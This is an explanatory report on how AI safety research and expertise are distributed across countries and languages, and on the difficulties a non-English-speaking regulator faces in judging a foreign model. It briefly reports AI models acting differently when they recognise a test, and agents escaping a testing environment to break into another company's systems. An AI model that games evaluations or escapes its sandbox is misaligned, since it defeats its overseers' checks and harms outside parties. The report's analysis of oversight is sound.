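# Where AI safety expertise sits, by country and language, and what that means for oversight worldwide

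## What does overseeing advanced AI require, and where does language come in?

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A few countries produce much of it, and most of it appears in English. But people use AI systems almost everywhere, and officials in many countries and languages have to judge whether they are safe. To do that, officials need specialists, some access to the systems, and a way to understand technical research that many of them cannot read comfortably.

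Advanced AI here means general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chat assistants, which can write, translate, program and answer questions in many fields. Developers train a model on large amounts of data. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand, and developers often cannot predict what a new model will do.

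Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Whose intentions should count is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole as candidates. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Others use red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that make the model misbehave.

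Several kinds of body do the checking:

- A regulator is a public body with legal power to supervise the companies that develop or use AI.
- An evaluator is a person or body, public or private, that tests models independently of their developer. Apollo Research, a private organisation, is one.
- An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models or researches how to test them, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Most institutes have no power to enforce rules, so one that finds a serious fault can report it but cannot order a remedy.

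### One regulator's decision

Suppose a company in California releases a new AI model, and a consumer-protection authority in an Andean country must decide whether the model is safe to offer to the public. The authority's officials work in Spanish, many of the people who will use the model speak Quechua at home, and the company's documents are in English. An authority in Hanoi or Maputo would have much the same task, which has five parts.

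1. Read the developer's safety report. Developers usually publish a document, often called a model card or system card, on a model's purpose, training data, test results and safeguards. Reading it takes technical English and enough knowledge of the field to notice what is missing. A good deal may be. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

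2. Judge the methods. Here the authority needs people who know the current research on testing, because a good score can mislead. Some recent models behave differently when they recognise a test. After examining one of Anthropic's Claude models, Apollo Research concluded for this reason that its own tests could not give reliable evidence of alignment, as Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, recount. An official who had not met this problem in the literature would probably take a clean result at face value. Judging methods also calls for details that companies often keep back, such as sample sizes and the techniques they used to draw out a model's abilities.

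3. Run tests, or pay someone else to. This takes engineers, computing power, time, and at the least the ability to send the model questions. For Quechua it also takes fluent speakers to write the questions and grade the answers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. An authority that starts only after release has more time but a worse view, since the public product comes with filters that can hide what the underlying model is able to do, and with usage limits that can keep a sample too small.

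4. Interpret the results. A score has to become a judgement about use in a particular country, with its own clinics, courts and elections, and this is the step where local knowledge counts for most. Statistical skill helps but does not settle the matter. Casper and Mindermann state that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability, so the authority must decide how much remaining doubt it will accept.

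5. Question the developer. The authority needs legal power or commercial leverage to get answers, and staff who can follow up on an evasive one, most likely in English.

Even specialists on the developer's premises can get little from that last step. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

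No single official will have all the skills on this list. Brundage and colleagues want professional auditors of AI companies to combine deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract when one cannot cover everything. They also don't want to depend entirely on governments for this expertise. The Andean authority would clearly have to get some of its expertise from abroad.

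### Access to answers and access to weights

Testing a model's answers requires only the ability to query it. The evaluator sends prompts, records the replies and compares them with some standard, without needing to know how the model produced the replies. Anyone with an account can do a modest version of this.

Interpretability research studies how a model arrived at its reply. The researcher reads the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output, and often changes them to see how the reply changes. This usually requires the model's weights, which commercial developers keep on their own servers, except for open-weight models, which anyone can download and, with enough computing power, run and inspect. Casper and Mindermann put the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the ability measured. A regulator can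 therefore study the inner workings of a model similar to the newest systems, but seldom those of the model it has to rule on.

Between the two lies a range of partial access. Charnock and colleagues divide it as follows.

| Access | What the evaluator can reach | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and replies, sometimes the model's written-out reasoning | Finding evident faults and some dangerous abilities; unreliable for detecting hidden triggers |
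| Grey-box | Also the probabilities behind each word, some activations, and limited retraining | More exact estimates, and drawing out behaviour that ordinary prompts miss |
| White-box | All activations, and full control over how to retrain the model | Interpretability tools and the most accurate assessment |

A developer can give evaluators white-box access without handing over a copy of the model, by letting them work on its internals through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises. In practice, outsiders mostly have black-box access or something close to it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition is making companies more restrictive, but that outside researchers and users see behaviour in real use that may never arise in a controlled test.

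The value of deeper access depends on what the auditor is checking. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, but a team that could only query the model did not. They then simulated audits, varying the depth of access, the number of queries, and the size of the neural network the auditor trained to do the checking. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access. For detecting a developer who passes off the model's response to a different input as the real one, access to the internals was decisive. For catching lies by large language models, a single layer of activations provided most of the benefit. The models audited in the first two tasks were small classifiers built for the experiment, so the pattern may not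 hold in every detail for a commercial chat model. If it does, the Andean authority could check for unequal treatment reasonably well from outside by sending the model many queries, but it would be badly placed to catch a company that doctored the replies.

### Where language comes in

Local officials cannot easily use knowledge published in English, and this inward barrier affects the decision at several points. It slows the authority's reading of the safety report. It does more damage when the authority judges the methods, because the warnings about misleading tests are scattered through research papers that nobody has translated. It also hinders officials when they question the company.

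The outward barrier is that international bodies overlook knowledge published in languages other than English. Suppose a university near the authority finds that the model gives Quechua speakers dangerous advice about medicines, and reports this in a Spanish-language journal. If the developer, the foreign safety institutes and the teams writing international assessments search only in English, the finding will not reach the people best able to correct the model.

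The language of a model's users is a separate issue from the language its overseers read. An authority staffed entirely by fluent English speakers would still have to find out how the model behaves in Quechua, and the documents would be of little help. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, observe that safety work concentrates on English, and that developers do not routinely list the languages a model supports or report its performance and safety in each. For example, they note that the French company Mistral claimed support for only a handful of languages while speakers of many others relied on its models. Charnock and colleagues' proposed scheme places the share of each language in the training data at the most extensive level of disclosure, so an authority that wanted to know how much Quechua had gone into the model would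 have to ask for more than a developer gives at the minimal level.

A Spanish translation of the safety report would help the officials read it, but they would still need a good set of Quechua test questions to learn how the model performs in Quechua. Some of the authority's difficulties come from its lack of specialists and access rather than from language. A regulator in an English-speaking country with the same gaps would get stuck at most of the same steps.

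### What counts as AI safety

Researchers also disagree about which harms AI safety covers. The narrow definition covers severe risks from advanced systems, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or systems escaping human control. The broad definition adds bias, loss of privacy and other harms that people already suffer, including some specific to a region. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find in *What Is AI Safety?* that many researchers endorse something close to the broad definition but follow the narrow one in their work.

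The case for the narrow reading is that a catastrophe could be irreversible and affect everyone, so it is worth studying even if it is unlikely. Evidence on such risks is also thin, so concentrated expert attention may add more there than elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues reasoned this way when they limited the 2026 International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, and left the broader concerns to other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel.

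Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad reading. They argue that research on bias and research on catastrophe are continuous, since both try to prevent harm from AI systems, and that funders and policymakers should weigh each project on its merits without first sorting it by type of harm. They reject the objection that everything would then count as safety, because much work on AI still would not, such as research on whether those who wield power through AI do so legitimately. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, adds the tactical concern that people who doubt predictions of human extinction may come to resist safety measures altogether if the two seem inseparable.

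Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, argues that the dominant, Western idea of AI safety favours speculative future scenarios over present harms. She says it also neglects the languages, values and experience of the global majority, a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania. She points to widely used benchmarks that require knowledge of American law, politics and culture, and proposes tests built on local material such as the West African school-leaving examination. Her paper is a commentary without measurements, and it does not show that catastrophic risks matter less to poorer countries, which would suffer from them too.

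*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, with a deliberately narrow definition of safety. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78% of the AI ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the sorting rules, which put most work on social bias under ethics and did not count catastrophic risk by itself as social harm. The study also used only titles and abstracts. More surprisingly, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with dangerous capabilities, biological risk, deception by models or methods of controlling them. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training, which a regulator might want whichever reading of safety it preferred.

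The definition of AI safety changes who counts as an expert. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, so an official who asks for "AI safety experts" in the narrow sense will meet few ethics researchers. Under the narrow definition, the Andean authority would look for specialists in weapons, computer security and loss of control, most of whom are abroad. The broad definition would add a local doctor who has studied the model's medical advice, or a linguist who works on Quechua. The definition also affects counts of AI safety researchers by country, which are hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. Silva's safety category, for example, came out smaller than Roytburg and Miller's for overlapping conferences because Roytburg and Miller included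 research on the robustness and explainability of AI systems in general.

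## Where is AI safety research done, and why there?

By the broadest count available, the United States produces the most AI safety research, followed by China. Many of the organisations that specialise in severe risks from the newest models are concentrated around San Francisco and London. The size of the American lead depends heavily on how safety is defined and how papers are counted when their authors' employers are unknown.

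### Articles by country

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes the most detailed figures. It is a data project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, and its latest release covers 2019 to 2024. ETO defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use. This includes alignment, monitoring of AI systems, robustness to misleading inputs, explanations of a system's decisions, and social bias, but excludes most research on privacy. To apply the definition, staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO kept only the keyword rules and similar shortcuts that reproduced those labels with a precision of at least 74%. It then trained a classifier on the output of these rules and ran it over all the English-language AI articles in its collection.

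According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article counts for a country if at least one author belongs to an organisation there. An article by authors in Boston and Bangalore counts once for the United States and once for India, and one by a Peruvian researcher at Stanford counts for the United States. In the table below, highly cited articles are those in the top 10% of their year by citations, and the last column shows them as a share of the country's total.

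| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, as share of own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 4.3% |
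| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 | 19.4% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 100 | 9.6% |

American and Chinese articles are about equally likely to be highly cited. The United States has 30% of the highly cited articles and China 16%, almost entirely because the United States publishes more articles. Among the highly cited articles, the American ones average 235 citations and the Chinese ones 172.

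Indian articles reach the most-cited tenth less than a third as often. Their recent surge does not explain this, because ETO ranks each article against others from the same year. India's fifth place by volume therefore overstates the influence of its research, at least as measured by citations.

Some small research communities have a higher share of highly cited articles than either of the two largest. Singapore is not among the ten countries with the most articles, so it published at most 931, the total for tenth-placed Japan. Of Singapore's articles, 165 were highly cited, or at least 17.7%. Joint authorship probably helps, since a paper written with American colleagues also counts in full for Singapore. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten for either articles or highly cited articles.

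These rates are useful for comparing countries with one another, but rates above 10% don't show that nearly every leading country is above average. Some articles have no information about where their authors work, so they count in the world total but not for any country. The ten countries with the most articles account for at most 57% of the total, whereas the ten with the largest number of highly cited articles account for up to 74% of all highly cited articles. The remaining articles, from other countries or with no known country, must be cited less often, which raises the rate of every country at the top of the list.

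ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies had made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. Its number for China is therefore a minimum, and ETO warns against using its figures to judge the country's total output. The figures for every country also omit secret and unpublished work, including much of what companies and armed forces do.

Even so, China seems to put less of its AI effort into safety than the United States. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China at about 36% of the world's AI publications in 2025, the United States at 12% and India at about 10%, whereas the United States leads China in safety research. The comparison is rough because the overall figures come from another dataset and cover a single year. ETO's own figures for other fields allow a better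 comparison. Chinese organisations contributed to 19% of articles on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, and American ones to 18%. In medical AI the shares were 15% and 21%. The American lead in safety is larger, at nine points.

The organisations with the most AI safety articles are mostly large universities with broad computer science departments. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). Tsinghua has the most highly cited articles. The ten leading companies include Microsoft, IBM, Tencent and the German engineering firm Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because AI companies publish a lot on their own websites. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database of research, so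 they had to collect them from the company's site. Counts based on academic records therefore tend to favour universities and older companies.

### Why the American share has halved

Earlier ETO releases, which also used a broad definition, gave the United States a much larger share. *The state of global AI safety research* put it at 40%, and *Still a drop in the bucket*, a year later, put it at 30%. American output grew by two thirds between 2019 and 2024, so the decline across the three figures does not mean that American safety research was collapsing.

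| Period | Safety articles | US share | Chinese share | US articles | US share of highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | about 12,000 | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | about 13,500 | 44% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 11,829 | 30% |

(The number of American articles in the first two rows, and the total in the last, follow from the published shares.)

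The changing period explains only part of the fall. Each release drops the oldest year and adds a new one, and research elsewhere has been growing faster. But the United States was publishing more each year, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised its number of articles. Instead, the number fell by well over a thousand. Growth alone should also have raised China's share, which did not change.

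ETO must therefore be counting differently. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations and an expanded classification of research fields. Corrected affiliations could have reduced the number of articles credited to the United States, and the new classification could have added more articles from other countries. Missing affiliations probably matter too, because each article without one lowers every country's share. But they can't by themselves explain why the ratio of American to Chinese articles fell from more than 3 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, unless they were more common in one country than the other. The published totals are too coarse to separate these effects. ETO's latest figures are good for comparing countries within one period, but the differences between releases are poor evidence of a trend.

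### Counting only the narrow field

ETO's definition of AI safety covers a paper on biased credit scoring as well as one on AI systems that deceive their supervisors. A narrower count of safety papers comes from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three conferences that publish much of the leading work in machine learning. They accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. Of these, 2,328 (4.2%) were about safety under a definition that excludes fairness, truthfulness and the reliability of ordinary systems. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the safety count is approximate.

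Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers. There were 457 papers on training models to behave as intended and only 9 on control, meaning methods for limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do.

The three conferences accepted 9 such papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, when they made up 8.3% of the programme. The share rose similarly across the wider set of ten conferences that Silva examined, from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Three quarters of the 2,328 papers appeared in 2025 or 2026, after the period ETO covers. ETO's table may therefore be a poor guide to which countries produce this kind of research now.

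Google DeepMind has authors on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. If each paper counts only for the organisation that led it, MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, comes first with 48, ahead of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's figure is probably a little high because it includes some papers that its members only co-wrote or supervised. The companies' counts are lower by this measure because their researchers often supervise or join projects that somebody else leads.

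Most of the recent growth has come from researchers with no visible tie to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a traceable link to one, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The dedicated organisations are publishing more than ever, but other researchers are adding papers much faster. The search for links relied on a list of known organisations and on each paper's opening pages and acknowledgements, so it will have missed some, but only a very large number of missed links would reverse the finding.

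### Who is missing from the counts

The conference figures do not show which countries these newcomers work in. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown by country of who writes interpretability or alignment papers, or a headcount of safety researchers by city. A rough estimate for 2025 puts the whole field at 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 of them in technical research. It covers only organisations on a hand-made list, which leaves out much university research and many Chinese institutes, and it does not break the total down by place.

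Collecting safety papers from a chosen list of labs and authors can make the research look more geographically concentrated than it is, because a count of authors by country will largely reflect who is on the list. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extended its collection of safety papers with work from 35 labs and other chosen authors. Most of the organisations it names are American or British, including Anthropic, Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests models for dangerous abilities.

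The author lists of two prominent reviews give some indication of where interpretability researchers work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda for the field and lists affiliations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Only two of those universities, Tel Aviv and Melbourne, are outside the United States and Britain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the field nearly two years later, has a wider spread, with authors in Switzerland, Germany, Israel, Canada and Abu Dhabi. Neither list includes an institution in China, India, Africa or Latin America. Authors tend to invite people they know, so these lists are better evidence of professional networks than of where all the work happens. Still, an official in Lima or Hanoi who wanted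 to consult either group would be writing to people far away, almost certainly in English.

### Why the work concentrates

Safety researchers gather where companies build the most advanced models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Fifty had authors at American institutions, 30 at Chinese ones and 5 at South Korean ones. Britain, France and Canada had one each. Companies produced 87 of the 95 on their own, and universities produced one. Which models count as notable is a matter of judgement, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much. A company about to release a model needs people to test and train it for safety, and it generally hires them where it already has offices.

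Developers also hold material that other researchers can study only by joining the company or collaborating with it. Strauss and colleagues list records of how people use a model, reports of safety incidents, the data used in fine-tuning (further training that shapes a model's behaviour), and the results of internal tests. This access seems to affect whose research others read. Strauss and colleagues compared five AI companies with six leading American universities and found 383 papers on safety and reliability with authors at the companies and 795 with authors at the universities. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. The study included no universities outside the United States, so it supports conclusions about companies and universities but not about countries.

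Access to computing power reinforces the pattern. According to Stanford HAI, the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. That count doesn't reflect their size, and researchers can rent computing power from another continent, so cost is more likely than distance to hold back a university in La Paz. Training even a medium-sized model repeatedly with small changes costs far more than sending questions to a finished one, and companies that already own the chips can let their staff use them.

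Money for independent safety research comes from very few sources. Of the 2,328 conference papers, 120 acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. The next most frequently acknowledged private funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. Funders can make grants abroad, but they will find it easier to judge people they have met, or whose supervisors they know. New organisations therefore have a reason to settle near their funders and possible recruits.

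Fellowships then bring in new researchers. MATS pairs them with experienced mentors for 12 weeks at its offices in Berkeley or London, with a possible funded extension of 6 to 12 months. A fellow from Bolivia or Vietnam would have to move, at least temporarily, and would finish with a supervisor, colleagues and probably job prospects in one of those cities. Universities have a similar effect. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) notes that AI researchers often stay in the country where they took their degree.

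High salaries at AI companies make it harder for other employers to recruit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British government pays less than the private sector, but that its institute has still attracted leading technical staff. A regulator in a poorer country would have to compete for the same people with a smaller budget and without the early access to new models that probably helps make the British jobs attractive.

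Immigration rules determine who can take up these opportunities, and the American advantage here is weakening. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The United States still has more of them than any other country. These figures cover AI as a whole, and safety researchers may not have followed the same trend. If they have, the next specialists to leave India or Brazil may well settle outside the United States.

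Finally, much of the field's knowledge travels informally. Many results appear as blog posts, technical reports or workshop papers, and some circulate in conversation well before that. In March 2026 the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 200 researchers, officials and practitioners to discuss subjects such as interpretability and the design of evaluations. Its organiser, the research group FAR.AI, held a similar meeting, the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), for nearly 200 people in South Korea that July. Regulators who rely on published papers will learn later than attendees which tests have stopped working.

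Older ties between countries affect who belongs to these networks. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compared three decades of co-authorship and citation in AI with what chance would produce. The United States and China have drifted apart and now form two poles. Britain and Germany have moved closer only to the United States, and developing countries only to China, while many other European countries have moved closer to both. The study covers all AI research, but if the same holds for safety, researchers in the countries with the least expertise are building their strongest new ties with China, while the United States still has the larger body of safety work, at least in English.

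No one seems to have measured how much each of these causes contributes, and they are hard to separate because they reinforce one another. A developer attracts specialists, who attract funders and fellowships. The fellowships train more specialists, and other developers open offices where they can hire them.

### Britain's rise

Britain shows that a country can become a centre of safety research without building many leading models. It produced one notable model in 2025, but it contributes to about 4% of the world's safety articles and 6% of the highly cited ones, the third-largest share of any country.

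Chatham House points to some of Britain's older advantages: Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial College, Google DeepMind's presence in London, and visas aimed at talented foreigners and company founders. It adds that American restrictions on foreign students have given British and other European universities a chance to recruit. It also counts the English language as an advantage, because English still dominates AI and countries such as Germany, France, Japan and South Korea therefore face extra barriers to collaborating and sharing resources. The point about language is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement. Germany publishes slightly more safety articles than Britain, but a smaller proportion of them are highly cited, which is at least consistent with that opinion.

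Britain's newer advantage is the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help. Cavanaugh and Singer also report that more than 12,500 people work in Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers and authorities. That work is much broader than research on advanced models, so the figure is not comparable to the rough worldwide estimate of 1,100 safety specialists.

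Private organisations also work in London. The Center for European Policy Analysis names Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, as one of the specialised evaluators that have appeared because no single body can cover every risk. Anthropic is expanding its London office from 200 places to 800, according to the trade publication TechRound, though most of those staff may not work on safety.

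Britain's position is still fragile. The institute cannot legally make companies hand over their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it depends on the companies' goodwill, and that its operating model, built around early access, has come under threat. Cavanaugh and Singer note that it is unclear on what terms Britain will be able to use the most advanced systems, which a few American and Chinese companies control. British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American, and some data centre projects face a 15-year wait for a grid connection. Chatham House adds that British firms have trouble raising capital. These problems don't prevent good research, but they make it unlikely that Britain will soon have several leading developers of its own for its researchers to work with.

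### What clustering gives, and what it costs

Concentration benefits the research, most clearly through mentoring. A newcomer who sits near experienced researchers can learn which problems are worth attempting and which results to distrust, and little of that appears in papers. Of the fellows who took part in the MATS extension in early 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and 75% had published their results in some form. In a survey of alumni, about a quarter said the programme had sped up a publication by at least a month. These figures are encouraging, but they have no comparison group, and MATS chooses people who would probably have done well anyway, so they do not show how much the shared office contributed.

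Working near developers gives researchers access to unreleased models and to the people who trained them. It also saves time, which matters in a field where a test can go out of date within months. Researchers who meet every week can drop a failed approach sooner than those who wait for a conference. An evaluator who finds a serious fault shortly before a release can also be heard sooner by people they already know.

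The main intellectual danger is shared blind spots among people who train together and read the same work. Silva, drawing on earlier research, describes the safety movement as a community united by concern about catastrophic risk, similar methods and overlapping funders. In Silva's sample, 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, and only 8 of 2,182 mentioned race. Leading developers' published safety policies have also converged on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva found two exceptions, Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere, whose policies also cover discrimination.

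This is evidence of uniformity, but geography may not be the cause. Reviewers at large machine learning conferences expect automated measurements, so papers there tend to report them whatever their subject and wherever their authors live. Most papers on racial bias also fell into another category under Silva's narrow definition. The evidence from co-authorship is a little stronger. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their network, the share of collaborations that stayed within either safety or ethics rose from 83% to 91%. Links between the two communities thus depend on relatively few people, and an outsider who knows none of them could easily hear only one side.

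Very small clusters are riskier still, because a couple of research groups are likely to determine which problems and methods the whole field takes up. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, found that the University of Virginia and the University of Oxford accounted for nearly all the work by leading institutions on fairness in systems that use networks of connected data. AI safety as a whole is much larger than that field, but some of its specialities, such as control, have only a handful of conference papers.

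Having more than one centre helps. An essay titled *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* warns that too much concentration encourages groupthink, and says the British and Californian communities already differ in identity and priorities. It argues that local hubs would let people start organisations and change careers without moving away. But a new hub needs mentors, and most experienced mentors live in the existing centres. The Seoul meeting applies the idea on a small scale, since a workshop can bring mentors to a new place for a few days and costs much less than a permanent office.

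Dependence on a few sources of money is a more practical worry. No other private funder on the acknowledgements list is close to Open Philanthropy's size, so a subject it stopped funding could struggle to replace the money. The danger is greatest for independent organisations. Only about 5% of the 2,328 conference papers credit Open Philanthropy, so most of the published field would carry on with support from universities, companies and public research budgets.

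Dependence on companies may have more influence on which questions get answered. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-stakes matters in real use, such as medical and financial advice, persuasion or misinformation. A consumer-protection authority would ask about these matters first. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. They have a commercial reason not to publicise faults in products they sell, but the low figure for universities suggests that lack of access to data on real use also matters.

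Government safety institutes also depend on politics. An institute's priorities can change when a new minister takes over, and it can lose its access because of a dispute between two governments or between a government and a company. An authority in a third country that relied on British test results would be exposed to these disputes without having any say in them.

How much location matters depends on the kind of research. Researchers can study the internals of an unreleased model only where its developer allows it, which for now mostly means in or near a few company offices. There is much less reason to cluster for research that needs only a public model or downloadable weights, and the rapid growth of safety research outside the dedicated organisations suggests that many people can do it without belonging to a hub. Cusco would be a better place than Berkeley to study how a model answers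 medical questions in Quechua, provided that somebody there had the training and the money.

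## In which languages is safety research written, and which languages does it study?

The language a safety study examines determines whose risks it can detect, but the study may be written in a language that many of those people can't read. A researcher in Cusco who tested a model's medical advice in Quechua would probably write up the results in English, so the paper would count as English-language research even though it studied Quechua. Similarly, a Chinese journal can carry an article in Chinese about American models tested in English.

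### The languages researchers study

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) measured which languages appear in safety research on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chat assistants. They searched papers from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language processing by computer, and collected nearly 300 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They recorded each paper's topic and languages by hand. If a paper did not name its languages, they looked up the data it used. They discarded 28% of the papers as unrelated to LLM safety, which left a little over 200.

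English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Yong and colleagues report that English-only work accounted for a disproportionate part of the growth, so its share of the research rose along with its lead. Chinese was the second most studied language, but researchers studied English nearly ten times as often.

Researchers seldom study a language other than English on its own, though exceptions include a study of disinformation on Bulgarian social media and one of offensive language in Nepali. Chinese, Arabic and Spanish appear mainly in papers that compare several languages, and Afrikaans appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. Such a paper can show that a model does worse in Afrikaans, but it has little room to explain why or to look for harms particular to South Africa. English-only papers are the majority in every area of safety, by the widest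 margin in alignment and jailbreaking (writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Almost no multilingual papers deal with privacy or policy.

About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never name the language they study, whereas every paper on other languages does. An official in Hanoi who reads that a safeguard works may have to trace the test data to learn that it was tested only in English. This would be easy to fix, because authors can already state which languages they studied when they submit a paper. Yong and colleagues ask the ACL to make that information public.

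Papers on a single language other than English were also 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear at workshops, which are usually less prestigious and easier to get into than the main conferences. Yong and colleagues suspect that such research has more difficulty getting accepted at the main conferences. They could not see rejected papers, so they cannot rule out other explanations, such as authors preferring a specialised audience. Whatever the reason, an official who followed only the main conferences would miss some of the research on languages other than English.

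The sample leaves out the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Yong and colleagues chose the ACL because they believed its venues covered the widest range of languages, so a broader sample would probably show an even larger share of work on English. The keyword search may have overstated that share, because it would have missed papers that address a safety problem without using the word "safety", as a paper on hate speech in Arabic might. The sample also ends in 2024, just before safety papers surged at the machine learning conferences.

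Developers' reports show a similar pattern. Yong and colleagues looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. Of the 24 models with a published system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in more than one language. Meta's report on Llama 3 gave red-teaming results for eight languages, and other developers have since adapted the model for languages outside that list, including Indonesian.

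### Datasets and benchmarks by language

Researchers and regulators who want to test a model usually start from an existing dataset. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 text datasets for testing or improving the safety of LLMs and found that 113 were exclusively in English. This figure is often repeated, including in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026). The review defined safety broadly, from social bias to power-seeking by AI systems, and included only datasets that anyone could download and that had appeared by 17 December 2024.

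| Language of the dataset | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 113 | 78.5% |
| Chinese only | 10 | 6.9% |
| Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean or Swedish only (one each) | 5 | 3.5% |
| English and at least one other language | 16 | 11.1% |

One of the 16 multilingual datasets covers 106 languages, but its test cases are machine translations from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages.

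Röttger and colleagues began with datasets they knew, asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, and followed up the references in each paper. They included only datasets on GitHub or Hugging Face, two American platforms. They would probably have missed a dataset that circulated only among Chinese researchers on Chinese sites, so ten is probably an undercount. They are less likely to have missed enough datasets to overturn the English majority.

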